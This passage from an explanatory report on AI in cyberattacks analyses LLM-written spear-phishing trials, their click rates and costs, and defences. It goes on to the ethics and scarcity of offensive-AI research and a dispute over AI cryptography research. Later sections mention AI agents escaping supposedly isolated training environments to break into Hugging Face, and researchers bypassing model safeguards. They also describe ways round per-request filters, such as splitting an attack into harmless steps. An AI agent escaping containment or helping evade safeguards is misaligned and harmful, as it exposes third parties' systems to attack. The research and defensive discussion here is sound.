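The Reuters test involved only 108 people and had no human-written emails for comparison. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues addressed both limitations in an experiment on the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They published it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether language models could take over the slow part of spear phishing, which is researching each recipient and writing them an email.

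### Groups and safeguards

The team found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 employees. It chose 100 of them at random to receive personalised emails written by a human, and 3,310 to receive personalised emails written by language models. The human, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, had the same information as the models and spent seven minutes on each email.

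The other 600, along with the 3,731 employees for whom the team found no public information, received one of two generic emails. A human prepared one and a language model prepared the other.

The emails were part of phishing training that the university already ran, with the approval of its administration and staff council. A week before the first email, the university told employees that an exercise was coming and gave them training material, but did not give the exact dates. The researchers read all the emails beforehand and removed four. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, and everyone received a debriefing afterwards.

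The team recorded clicks anonymously so that the university couldn't punish anyone for clicking. The training was compulsory, so employees did not give individual consent and could not withdraw. The study's code is available only to security institutions and academic collaborators, after an ethical review.

The advance warning probably lowered the click rates, since an earlier experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite found more clicks among people who had received no warning. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised the rates. This effect may have been small, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested it on them.

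Like the Reuters test, the experiment belongs to the third stage of demonstration.

### Click rates

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Personal, written by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

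The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9 per cent. The 10.0 per cent rate for automatic personal emails is based on all 3,310 emails sent, while the other rates are based only on delivered emails. The comparable rate would be 10.4 per cent.

The paper reports that personal emails had 2.74 times the click rate of generic ones. Recipients clicked on 354 of all 3,276 personal emails (10.8 per cent) and 144 of all 3,653 generic ones (3.94 per cent). These totals include the human-written personal emails, without which the ratio is about 2.6 (10.0 divided by 3.9). *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, gives a ratio of 2.4, which matches a comparison with the human-written generic email alone.

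All three ratios probably overstate the effect, because they compare different kinds of people. Most recipients of the generic emails were employees without public information, and only 3.6 per cent of them clicked. Among employees with public information, 32 of 547 (5.9 per cent) clicked on a generic email. The click rate for automatically personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5, since the estimate depends on only 32 clicks. Personalisation still helped, but the paper's claim that it "almost triples" the click rate is too strong.

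The subjects of the emails may explain some of the remaining difference. The personal emails covered many subjects, but each generic group received emails on only one, so a poor choice of subject would have lowered the click rate for the whole group. Some employees may also have recognised the human-written generic email, because it resembled ones from earlier training. Two similar exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent.

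The human's 24.2 per cent comes from only 99 emails, so that writer's true rate could be between about 17 and 34 per cent. Even 17 per cent is well above the models' rate. But one expert isn't a fair sample of human writers, and many criminals would presumably do worse. The models were small and ran on the team's own computers, and Czybik and colleagues expect more capable models to do better.

### More information, fewer clicks

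The researchers divided the employees who had public information about them into three groups by how much of it the models could use. The group with the most information was the least likely to click, although the researchers had expected more information to make the emails more convincing.

| Public information | Click rate, automatic personal emails | Click rate, generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 5.5% |
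| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Personalisation more than doubled the click rate in the first group and made almost no difference in the last. Czybik and colleagues suggest that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept less closely to the facts about the recipient. However, they measured only small differences in the texts. In the group with the most information, for example, the typical email reused 17 per cent of the words in the recipient's profile, compared with 18 per cent in the other two groups.

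It's also possible that people with a large public profile get more unsolicited personal emails and have learned to distrust them. They would be warier of the personal emails but no warier of the generic ones. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers didn't vary how much information the models had about the same person.

### Cost per click

The team estimated that personalised emails to all 4,010 people with public information would cost about $120, or 3 cents each, including web searches and computing. The paper's introduction instead gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each. The $150 may be a rounded budget or include other expenses.

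The models' 330 clicks cost 30 cents each at 3 cents an email, or 45 cents each at 4.5 cents an email. The human writer took 11 hours and 40 minutes to prepare 100 emails that led to 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. At $20 an hour, each of those clicks would cost $9.72, about 32 times the lower figure for the models. This calculation leaves out the labour of building the automated system, but an attacker can spread that over every campaign that uses it.

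Generic emails are cheaper still, because one text serves everybody, so it is fairer to judge personalisation by the clicks it adds. If the 3,177 people who received automatic personal emails had been sent generic ones instead, and 5.9 per cent had clicked, there would have been about 186 clicks. Personalisation added about 144 more, at a cost of roughly 70 cents each.

An attacker who needs only one employee to click can make up for weaker emails by sending more of them. If recipients act independently, ten emails from the human have a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one click and take 70 minutes to prepare. Thirty automated emails have a 96 per cent chance and cost 90 cents. Writing to all 3,310 employees by hand would take about 386 hours, or nearly ten working weeks.

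The difference in quality matters more when the attacker needs one particular person, such as the employee who approves payments. Seven minutes is little time to spend on more than doubling the chance of success with a valuable target. Faster personalisation mainly increases the risk to ordinary employees, on whom criminals would not otherwise have spent seven minutes.

### Other comparisons with human writers

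Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models or people write better phishing messages. The results are hard to combine because the experiments differed in their participants, comparison messages and measures of success.

| Experiment | Measure | Written by AI | Written by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 112 people | Clicks | Up to 44% | Up to 79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Clicks | 54% | 54% |
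| IBM, 2023 | Clicks | 11% | 14% |
| Braunschweig, personal emails | Clicks | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Brigham Young University | People's own judgements | 28% | 21% |

For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding's team tested emails on 112 people. Emails that people wrote using a set of rules based on psychology did much better than those from GPT-4. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding and others sent emails to 101 recruits in four groups. Fully automated emails and those by human experts both had a click rate of 54 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for emails that a model wrote with human help and 12 per cent for a control group.

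If the four groups were about the same size, each had only about 25 people, and a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 72 per cent. The tie therefore doesn't prove that the models were as good as the experts. But a tie would be unlikely, even in groups this small, if the human advantage were as large as in Braunschweig. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Heiding's team tested leading models, while the Braunschweig team used small ones.

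The two experiments also differ in how likely people were to click on any email. Heiding's participants had signed up for a study, while the Braunschweig employees were at work and had just received a warning about phishing. This may explain why even the best emails in Braunschweig had less than half the click rate of the automated emails in Heiding's later study.

Companies' tests suggest models have been catching up. SecurityWeek reports that in IBM's 2023 test, human-written emails had a click rate of 14 per cent and AI-written ones 11 per cent. In experiments by the security company Hoxhunt, AI was 31 per cent less effective than human experts in 2023 and 24 per cent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it benefits if customers think the threat is growing, but its results are consistent with the improvement between Heiding's two studies.

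#### Generic emails

Czybik and colleagues list three larger trials, each with more than 9,000 participants, that compared AI and human writing without personalising each message. In the largest, with 36,699 participants, AI-written emails had click rates above 30 per cent in some organisations, particularly smaller companies, and sometimes beat traditional phishing emails. Another, with 23,743 participants, found that a model's emails often seemed more credible than others. The third, *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), covered about 9,000 employees of a public university over 11 months and found that AI-written messages could match human-written ones.

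The generic emails in Braunschweig fit this last result, since the difference between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent could easily be due to chance. When everyone gets the same text, a person has to write only one good email, so a model saves little work.

Personalising phishing emails worked even before language models made it easy. In an experiment with about 5,000 employees of an Israeli institution, researchers at Tel Aviv University found that people interacted more with personalised phishing emails.

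#### Different baselines

The choice of comparison email can change the apparent effect of AI as much as the model can, because a personalised email will seem more effective beside a random scam than beside a plausible message from the recipient's workplace. In Heiding's study of 101 people, the automated emails did 4.5 times as well as the control emails, a much larger advantage than in Braunschweig. In the earlier study of 112 people, the control emails came from online databases of real phishing and were not written for the recipients. The Braunschweig team adapted its generic emails to the university.

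*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) has the same problem. It found that people were less suspicious of AI-written personalised messages than of real phishing emails from an industry database. The researchers never sent the messages to the people whose public posts they had used. The result is good evidence that AI can write messages that are more plausible than the average scam message, but not that it can outdo a careful human with the same information.

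#### Judgements instead of clicks

Participants in research from Brigham Young University (BYU) ranked AI-written and human-written messages by how convincing they were, according to Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), although KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* says that the AI-written messages fooled people about 28 per cent of the time and the human-written ones 21 per cent. News reports in September 2026 presented the research as evidence that AI had overtaken human scammers. The research had begun about three years earlier with GPT-4, so it does not test current models.

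*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study, used text messages written for willing participants. People who know they are judging scams read more carefully than someone hurrying through an inbox, and they risk nothing by calling a message convincing. Their answers can help compare two messages but don't predict how many people would click.

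*Engineered Persuasion*, a newer BYU survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), has the same limitation because it included no human-written emails. It asked 180 US workers to judge AI-written emails containing different amounts of information about their jobs. They said they would open the link 31.9 per cent of the time when the emails contained the least information and 43.0 per cent when they contained the most. Wrong or vague details often made people more suspicious, which may also have happened in Braunschweig when a model confused its facts.

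KSL also reported that messages mentioning a colleague were "2.3 times more likely" to get a click. This probably comes from an odds ratio of 2.29 in the survey, where the stated click rate was only 1.35 times as high for these messages (43.0 per cent against 31.9 per cent). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the two rates correspond to odds of 0.75 and 0.47, a ratio of 1.6. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for some people being readier to click than others, raises this ratio to 2.29.

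#### Conversations

None of these experiments tested what happens after the first message. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes a study of scams that begin with a friendly or romantic text conversation and later turn to fake investments. The study suggests that a chatbot can do most of the work of such a scam more effectively than a human. An experiment based on a single email, like the one in Braunschweig, can't measure this ability. If chatbots are better at keeping a conversation going than at starting one, click rates will underestimate their value to criminals.

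### From clicks to harm

The links in Braunschweig led to a harmless page, so the experiment can't show how many of the 330 clicks would have ended in a stolen password.

Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* gives a rough idea of how many people who click go on to submit a password. In exercises with 14 million recipients, 5.42 per cent clicked and 1.99 per cent submitted a password, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). About 37 per cent of those who clicked therefore submitted one. At the same rate, the 330 clicks in Braunschweig would have produced about 121 passwords at 82 cents each. The rate could differ for personal emails, because people who click on them may be more trusting than Fortra's clickers, or merely curious about why a stranger is writing to them.

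The models' cost advantage doesn't depend much on the exact proportion of clickers who give away a password. If everyone who clicked on a human-written email gave one away, which is the best possible result for the human, each password would cost $9.72 at $20 an hour. The models' passwords would still be cheaper if just over 3 per cent of the people who clicked on their emails gave one away.

A 2026 analysis by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing exercises, shows that clicks and password leaks don't always move together. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* describes 2.47 million simulated attacks over 12 months, though its findings come from 123,692 people at the 648 organisations with complete records. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company compared organisations and users at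 different stages of their training. Between the six-month and 12-month stages, clicks fell by 27 per cent, password leaks by 41 per cent and reports of suspicious emails by 19 per cent.

Password leaks fell by a larger proportion than clicks, with the number of leaks per click falling by about 19 per cent. Someone who looked only at the click rate would have underestimated the fall in leaks and missed the drop in reporting, which gives the security team less warning of an attack.

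Pistachio highlights that by the end, users reported emails nearly twice as often as they clicked on them. But part of the improvement in this ratio came from clicks falling faster than reports. The groups at the two stages overlapped but were not identical, so some of the changes may come from differences between people rather than training.

The difficulty of the test email also has a large effect on click rates. Keepnet, another training company, cites a median click rate of about 1.4 per cent for email exercises in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* describes a large training trial in San Diego in which the most effective emails reached 30 per cent. In the same trial, 56 per cent of participants clicked at least once. That share can be high even when people rarely click on any one email, because a person with a 4 per cent chance of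 clicking on each email has a 39 per cent chance of clicking on at least one in 12.

Click rates also exclude fraud that doesn't need a link. They count every click equally, although one click by a network administrator may be worth more to an attacker than a hundred by people with little access.

Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Barracuda that spear phishing made up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. Each three-cent email may be less dangerous than those spear-phishing emails, because attackers in 2023 presumably chose most of their targets carefully and put more work into deceiving them. Mass personalisation also reaches many people with less to steal.

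### Defences against personalised phishing

Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the damage after a successful attack, training people to expect personalised phishing emails, and reducing unnecessary personal information online. They consider limiting damage the most reliable defence, because some recipients will always click.

Organisations can require a second login check, give each employee access only to what they need, and divide the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Monitoring can help them find and isolate a compromised machine quickly. These measures work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. However, Fortra warns that some phishing kits can get round a second login check.

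The evidence for training is mixed. The San Diego trial that heise online describes found an improvement of only 1.7 per cent. More than half the people who received a lesson after clicking spent no more than ten seconds on it. Researchers at Tel Aviv University likewise found that the timing and content of training made no significant difference to click rates. In contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training at 20 organisations halved successful simulated attacks within six months.

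How organisations test their staff may explain some of this disagreement. Pogorelec points out that employees can learn to recognise familiar test emails without getting better at spotting new ones. The Braunschweig results are consistent with this, because employees clicked less on a generic email like those in their earlier training than on personal emails. Training that includes personal emails might help, but the experiment didn't test it.

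Training people to spot AI writing is unlikely to help. BYU's participants correctly guessed whether a person or AI had written a message only 52 per cent of the time, according to KSL, barely better than chance. The BYU researchers instead advise people to type in a website's address themselves, or to contact the supposed sender through a phone number or other channel they already know is genuine. These checks work even when the message is perfectly written.

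Removing all of someone's public information from the web would prevent emails based on it, but removing only some may achieve little. The Braunschweig employees with the least public information clicked on personal emails twice as often as those with the most. Czybik and colleagues accept that universities and public bodies have to publish many names, roles and email addresses, so they recommend leaving out only what isn't needed.

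Spam filters may improve if they also use language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of Heiding's study of 101 people, found that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90 per cent of phishing emails with few false alarms. But only 18 of the 381 emails in the larger test set were legitimate. Even with no false alarms in 18 emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent, which would make a filter unusable in an office where most emails are legitimate.

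Reporting can make up for some of what filters miss, because once one employee reports an attack, the security team can search for related messages and remove them. In Fortra's exercises, 10.5 per cent of recipients reported the email. At that rate, if an attacker sends 30 emails, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one recipient will report the attack, the same as the chance of at least one click in the earlier example. Sending more emails therefore raises the chance of a report as well as the chance of a click.

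Personalisation may weaken this defence. Among people in Francia and colleagues' 2026 BYU survey who said they wouldn't click, the share who would report the email fell from 37 to 28 per cent as it became more personal, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. The Braunschweig employees had instructions to delete suspicious emails. Deleting an email protects the recipient but doesn't warn colleagues who may have received a different version of the same attack.

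## Why few researchers study these uses

Researchers have published far more on some of these uses than on others. In six years they published 183 papers on deep-learning attacks in side-channel analysis, and language-model attack agents have also become a busy field. They have done much less work on reinforcement-learning agents that break into networks, and have run few large trials of personalised phishing.

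Only six of the 66 papers in McFadden and colleagues' 2026 review of deep reinforcement learning were about penetration testing. This understates the interest in attacks, because another 15 were about altering malware or other input so that a detector misjudges it, and ten were about finding flaws in software and websites. The review also leaves out less prominent work, because the reviewers kept only papers that had many citations or came from leading venues. That cut their 1,603 search results to 363 before they checked what each paper was about.

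Research on language-model agents has grown quickly. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito found 54 papers since 2023 that introduced such an agent for penetration testing and reported results. They left out papers that only measured what existing models could do.

Only a handful of published phishing trials have had thousands of participants. Companies test far more people. The exercises in Fortra's report reached 14 million recipients, but experiments with proper comparison groups and published methods are scarce.

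### Academic papers and industry briefings

In *On the Offensive Potential of AI*, Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) examined 95 research papers and 38 briefings from industry conferences such as Black Hat. They also surveyed 549 people with varied backgrounds and collected the opinions of 12 experts. They found worrying ways to use AI in attacks today, including some that earlier reviews had overlooked.

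Academics mostly attacked toy systems, while industry speakers mostly attacked real ones. Among the academic papers that built an attack on a computer system, Schröer and colleagues classed 48 as using a toy system and 21 as using a real one. Among the industry briefings, 26 used a real system and three used a toy one. All 18 academic papers that built autonomous agents used toy systems, and only one briefing was about such agents.

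The difference probably reflects what each audience rewards. A conference speaker can attract a large audience by breaking a real product, while an academic can publish a better learning method after testing it on a simplified network. Nearly all of this material dates from 2023 or earlier, so it offers little evidence about the newer language-model agents.

In a survey by Mirsky and colleagues, industry experts ranked reverse engineering as the top threat, while academics chose the spoofing of biometric checks such as face recognition. Both groups ranked impersonation second. Since impersonation is central to phishing, a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the shortage of large phishing trials.

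### Technical difficulty and scarce data

Kujanpää and colleagues thought in 2021 that few people had trained attack agents because the problem was so hard. Later events support this explanation. The language models of early 2023 had limited hacking skills and were awkward to connect to other software, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026). Connecting them became easier in 2024, and researchers then released many new agents. One existing agent improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when its developers switched to models from around November 2025.

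The number of papers rose fast although neither the law nor the ethical rules had become noticeably more lenient in the meantime, which suggests that law and ethics were not the main obstacles. Some of the growth must also come from general excitement about language models, which drew researchers to almost every subject.

Reinforcement learning still lacks this shortcut. McFadden and colleagues point out that security researchers usually have to build their own training environments because few standard ones exist. Only 27 of the 66 papers fully specified the task the agent was learning, which makes it hard for another team to set up the same task.

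Training data is also hard to get. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploiting AI for Attacks* that building an offensive tool takes AI expertise, data and computing power, and that many researchers have to create their own training data. Records of complex attacks on real systems are especially scarce, partly because releasing them may be unethical. Labelling is also expensive because only specialists can label malware.

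### Deception, consent and the law

A realistic phishing trial has to deceive its participants to some extent, because people who know exactly what the researchers are testing read their email more carefully. Ethics boards can allow this, but safeguards like those in Braunschweig take work to arrange, and few researchers have access to an employer with thousands of staff that is willing to take part. Nobody seems to have counted the proposals that ethics boards rejected or that researchers never submitted, so we don't know how much research these obstacles prevent.

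Ethics boards have had much less influence on research into attack agents, because an experiment on isolated machines usually involves no human participants. Happe and Cito judged that nine of the 54 papers they examined might have needed an ethics review, but none of the nine reported one. In four of the nine, the agent reached a practice system over the public internet, where a mistake could have affected someone else's computer.

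Security conferences have begun to fill this gap. In 2026, six leading conferences had ethics requirements and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. USENIX Security, where the Braunschweig study appeared, requires authors to analyse who could be harmed and to describe either how they reduced the risks or which risks remain. These rules are too recent to explain why so few people studied attack agents in earlier years.

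Computer-misuse laws generally make it a crime to enter someone else's system without permission, even for research. These laws rule out the fourth stage of demonstration and allow the third only if researchers find an owner who will agree. Researchers can still legally attack a simulator, a cyber range or a machine they own, so the law is a better explanation for why so much of this work stays in the laboratory than for why there is so little of it.

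An autonomous agent adds a legal risk, because its operator can't be sure which systems it will enter. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Happe and colleagues argue that responsibility for such an attack is hard to assign when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and someone else starts it.

Export controls have also worried researchers. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to their list. Researchers and software companies protested that the rule would obstruct routine work, such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the countries later narrowed the rule to allow harmless security work.

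### Fear of helping attackers

Some researchers withhold material that criminals might use, as the Windows 7 team did with its code. Few people who build language-model agents do this, although many acknowledge the danger.

An earlier version of Happe and Cito's study covered 15 prototypes, and 13 of the papers discussed ethics. Their main justifications were giving more people access to penetration testing and preparing defenders for attackers who use AI. In the larger sample of 54 papers, 39 mentioned the shortage of testers or wider access to security, and only eight cited preparing defenders.

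| What the paper reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protection for the test environment | 49 (91%) |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 (69%) |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 (57%) |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 (31%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |

Most teams took precautions to keep the agent from damaging their own laboratory, but few did anything to protect people whom a criminal might attack with it. Half of the papers came with public code or included attack prompts. Only four teams said they withheld their code or restricted access for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention whether the agent was available.

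Teams that released material acknowledged possible misuse in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for teams that didn't. Many researchers evidently publish despite recognising the danger. But the sample can't include projects that researchers abandoned as too dangerous, so it may understate how much fear of misuse discourages research.

Nine teams deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the developer how they did it. Happe and Cito stress that they measured what the papers disclosed, not how the researchers behaved. They also doubt that the new conference rules will change much, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harm without preventing it.

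### Work that stays secret

Published papers leave out some of what people have tried. An intelligence agency that publishes a working method gives its targets a chance to block it, and a criminal who publishes one also risks arrest. Phishing-training companies have results from millions of test emails but mostly publish summaries. AI developers have released few details of how they train their models on security exercises.

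Some researchers compromise by publishing only part of their work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) was based partly on flaws that were not yet public. The team released anonymised results and the means to repeat the overall analysis, but withheld the private targets, the instructions for exploiting them and the full records of what the agents did. They admit that outsiders therefore can't fully rerun the experiments.

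### Why chip testing is different

Side-channel researchers avoid most of these obstacles. They can buy a chip, load their own program onto it and attack it without deceiving anyone or breaking into anyone else's system. Recording traces is slow, but they can collect as much labelled data as they have time for. They can also easily check whether the attack found the right key.

The results also have buyers. Manufacturers need certificates for products such as bank cards, and specialised laboratories attack the chips before granting a certificate. Government agencies support the field too, as ANSSI did by releasing ASCAD. A laboratory that finds a leak can report it while the manufacturer still has time to change the design.

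Publishing side-channel work, as Google did with GPAM, is also usually less dangerous because an attacker still has to get measuring equipment close to the target. Happe and colleagues similarly argue that the high cost of a laboratory limits the misuse of biological weapons, whereas anyone can start using a language model cheaply.

Chip testing is also subject to secrecy, because a manufacturer has little reason to publish a failed test. Researchers who break a commercial product, as one team did with Google's Titan security key, face the same decisions about disclosure as anyone else who finds a security flaw.

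### The case for more offensive research

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that defenders need their own attack agents. Because skilled hackers are scarce, attackers have had to choose between careful attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands. An agent could tailor its attack to each of thousands of targets.

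An attack agent could be profitable even if it rarely succeeded. Suppose a successful attack earns $1,000. If a person spends $500 worth of time on each attempt, more than half the attempts must succeed for that person to make a profit. If an agent spends $2 per attempt, one success in 400 is enough. A small business then becomes worth attacking even if it uses an obscure program that nobody would have bothered to study before.

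Zhuo and colleagues don't expect AI developers' safeguards to prevent these uses. Removing attack code from a model's training data leaves its general programming skill intact, and criminals can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. Filters that check one request at a time may miss an attack split into many harmless-looking steps.

Some researchers conclude that attackers will get capable agents whatever responsible developers do, so defenders should find out first how those agents will behave. Ordinary tools can list a system's flaws but are poor at predicting which ones an attacker will combine and in what order. Running an attack agent on a copy of the system could show this.

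To limit the danger, Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping the agents in isolated, closely monitored cyber ranges and restricting access according to each agent's capabilities. Records of the agents' attacks would help train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Developers could release these defensive agents more widely.

They argue that criminals may use a tool even if it often fails, since early phishing kits were also unreliable and criminals used them because they were cheap. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks, which supports this argument.

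A more serious objection is that the plan depends on containment. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI agents practising attacks in supposedly isolated environments broke into Hugging Face. A cyber range has to contain an agent whose training makes it better at escaping. Separating attack from defence is also difficult, because an agent that finds a flaw in order to repair it could also exploit it.

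Zhuo and colleagues could answer that avoiding this research wouldn't remove the risk. If attack skills come from general improvements in AI, as AISI has warned, testing at least lets everyone know about them. This is a good argument for testing existing models, but a weaker one for training new models to attack better, because that would add to the danger before defenders had used the results.

### The case for restraint

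Happe and colleagues accept that attack agents may eventually help defenders, particularly organisations that can't afford a penetration test. In the short term they expect attackers to gain more, because attacking takes fewer resources than defending. An attacker can use a new agent the same day, while a company may need weeks to test and install patches.

They also think new language-model agents are harder to control than older tools. An older tool has a fixed set of functions and takes some skill to use, but nobody can predict what an agent might do, how much damage it might cause or who will be able to use it. Older tools sometimes had one of these problems, but their other limits compensated for it.

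In their view, the principle of doing no harm requires researchers to withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier for criminals much more than it helps defenders. They suggest that review boards could assess this before publication, as they do for research on dangerous diseases. For example, a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure on its own should stay unpublished and run only in isolation.

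In *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, Marinelli (2025) considers agents that solve capture-the-flag exercises worth developing because they could make security testing cheaper at fairly low risk. Marinelli considers AI-powered malware too dangerous to justify, and wants better defences against it first.

Marinelli's judgement has not held up well. It relied partly on the performance of GPT-4.5, which solved 53 per cent of high-school-level exercises, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview could solve most expert-level ones. The paper also links to code for reproducing its study, which included a test of a self-spreading AI worm, so even an advocate of restraint may see value in publishing.

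The main weakness of restraint is that it binds only the people who agree to it. If a university withholds an agent that a criminal can build from a downloaded model and free software, only defenders go without it. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) make a related point about government controls in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. Restricting the model is "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent's ability also depends on the software around the model and the way people test it.

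Their example is the suspension of two leading models under US export controls in June 2026, reportedly because people could get round a model's safeguards by asking it to read a program's code and fix its flaws. Programmers make that request every day for good reasons, so it is hard to block the dangerous use without also blocking the defensive one.

Advocates of restraint can reply that even a temporary delay is useful. Most criminals are not experts, and each month without a ready-made tool gives organisations time to repair known flaws. The delay helps only if organisations use the time and researchers tell them enough to know what to repair.

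### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A recent dispute raised the same questions about research on the mathematics of encryption, which would affect far more devices than a leak in one chip. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that The New York Times based its report of 3 December on unnamed sources, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by the next day.

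On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

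Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement of 5 December that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that disclosure should be careful but the research should not be slowed, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

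Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately, wait for a repair and then publish. This works poorly for an encryption method that millions of products use, because no single manufacturer can repair it and replacing it everywhere could take years. Publishing before it is replaced would help attackers, but keeping quiet would give users less reason to replace it.

Secrecy also protects users only until someone else finds the same weaknesses, which may not take long if several companies have similar models. Meanwhile, outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or look for better replacements. The NSA's two roles make its advice harder to judge, since a weakness that endangers American communications could also help the agency read foreign ones. One way to reduce the conflict is to let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence,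 and to tell the public which methods to replace without explaining how to break them.
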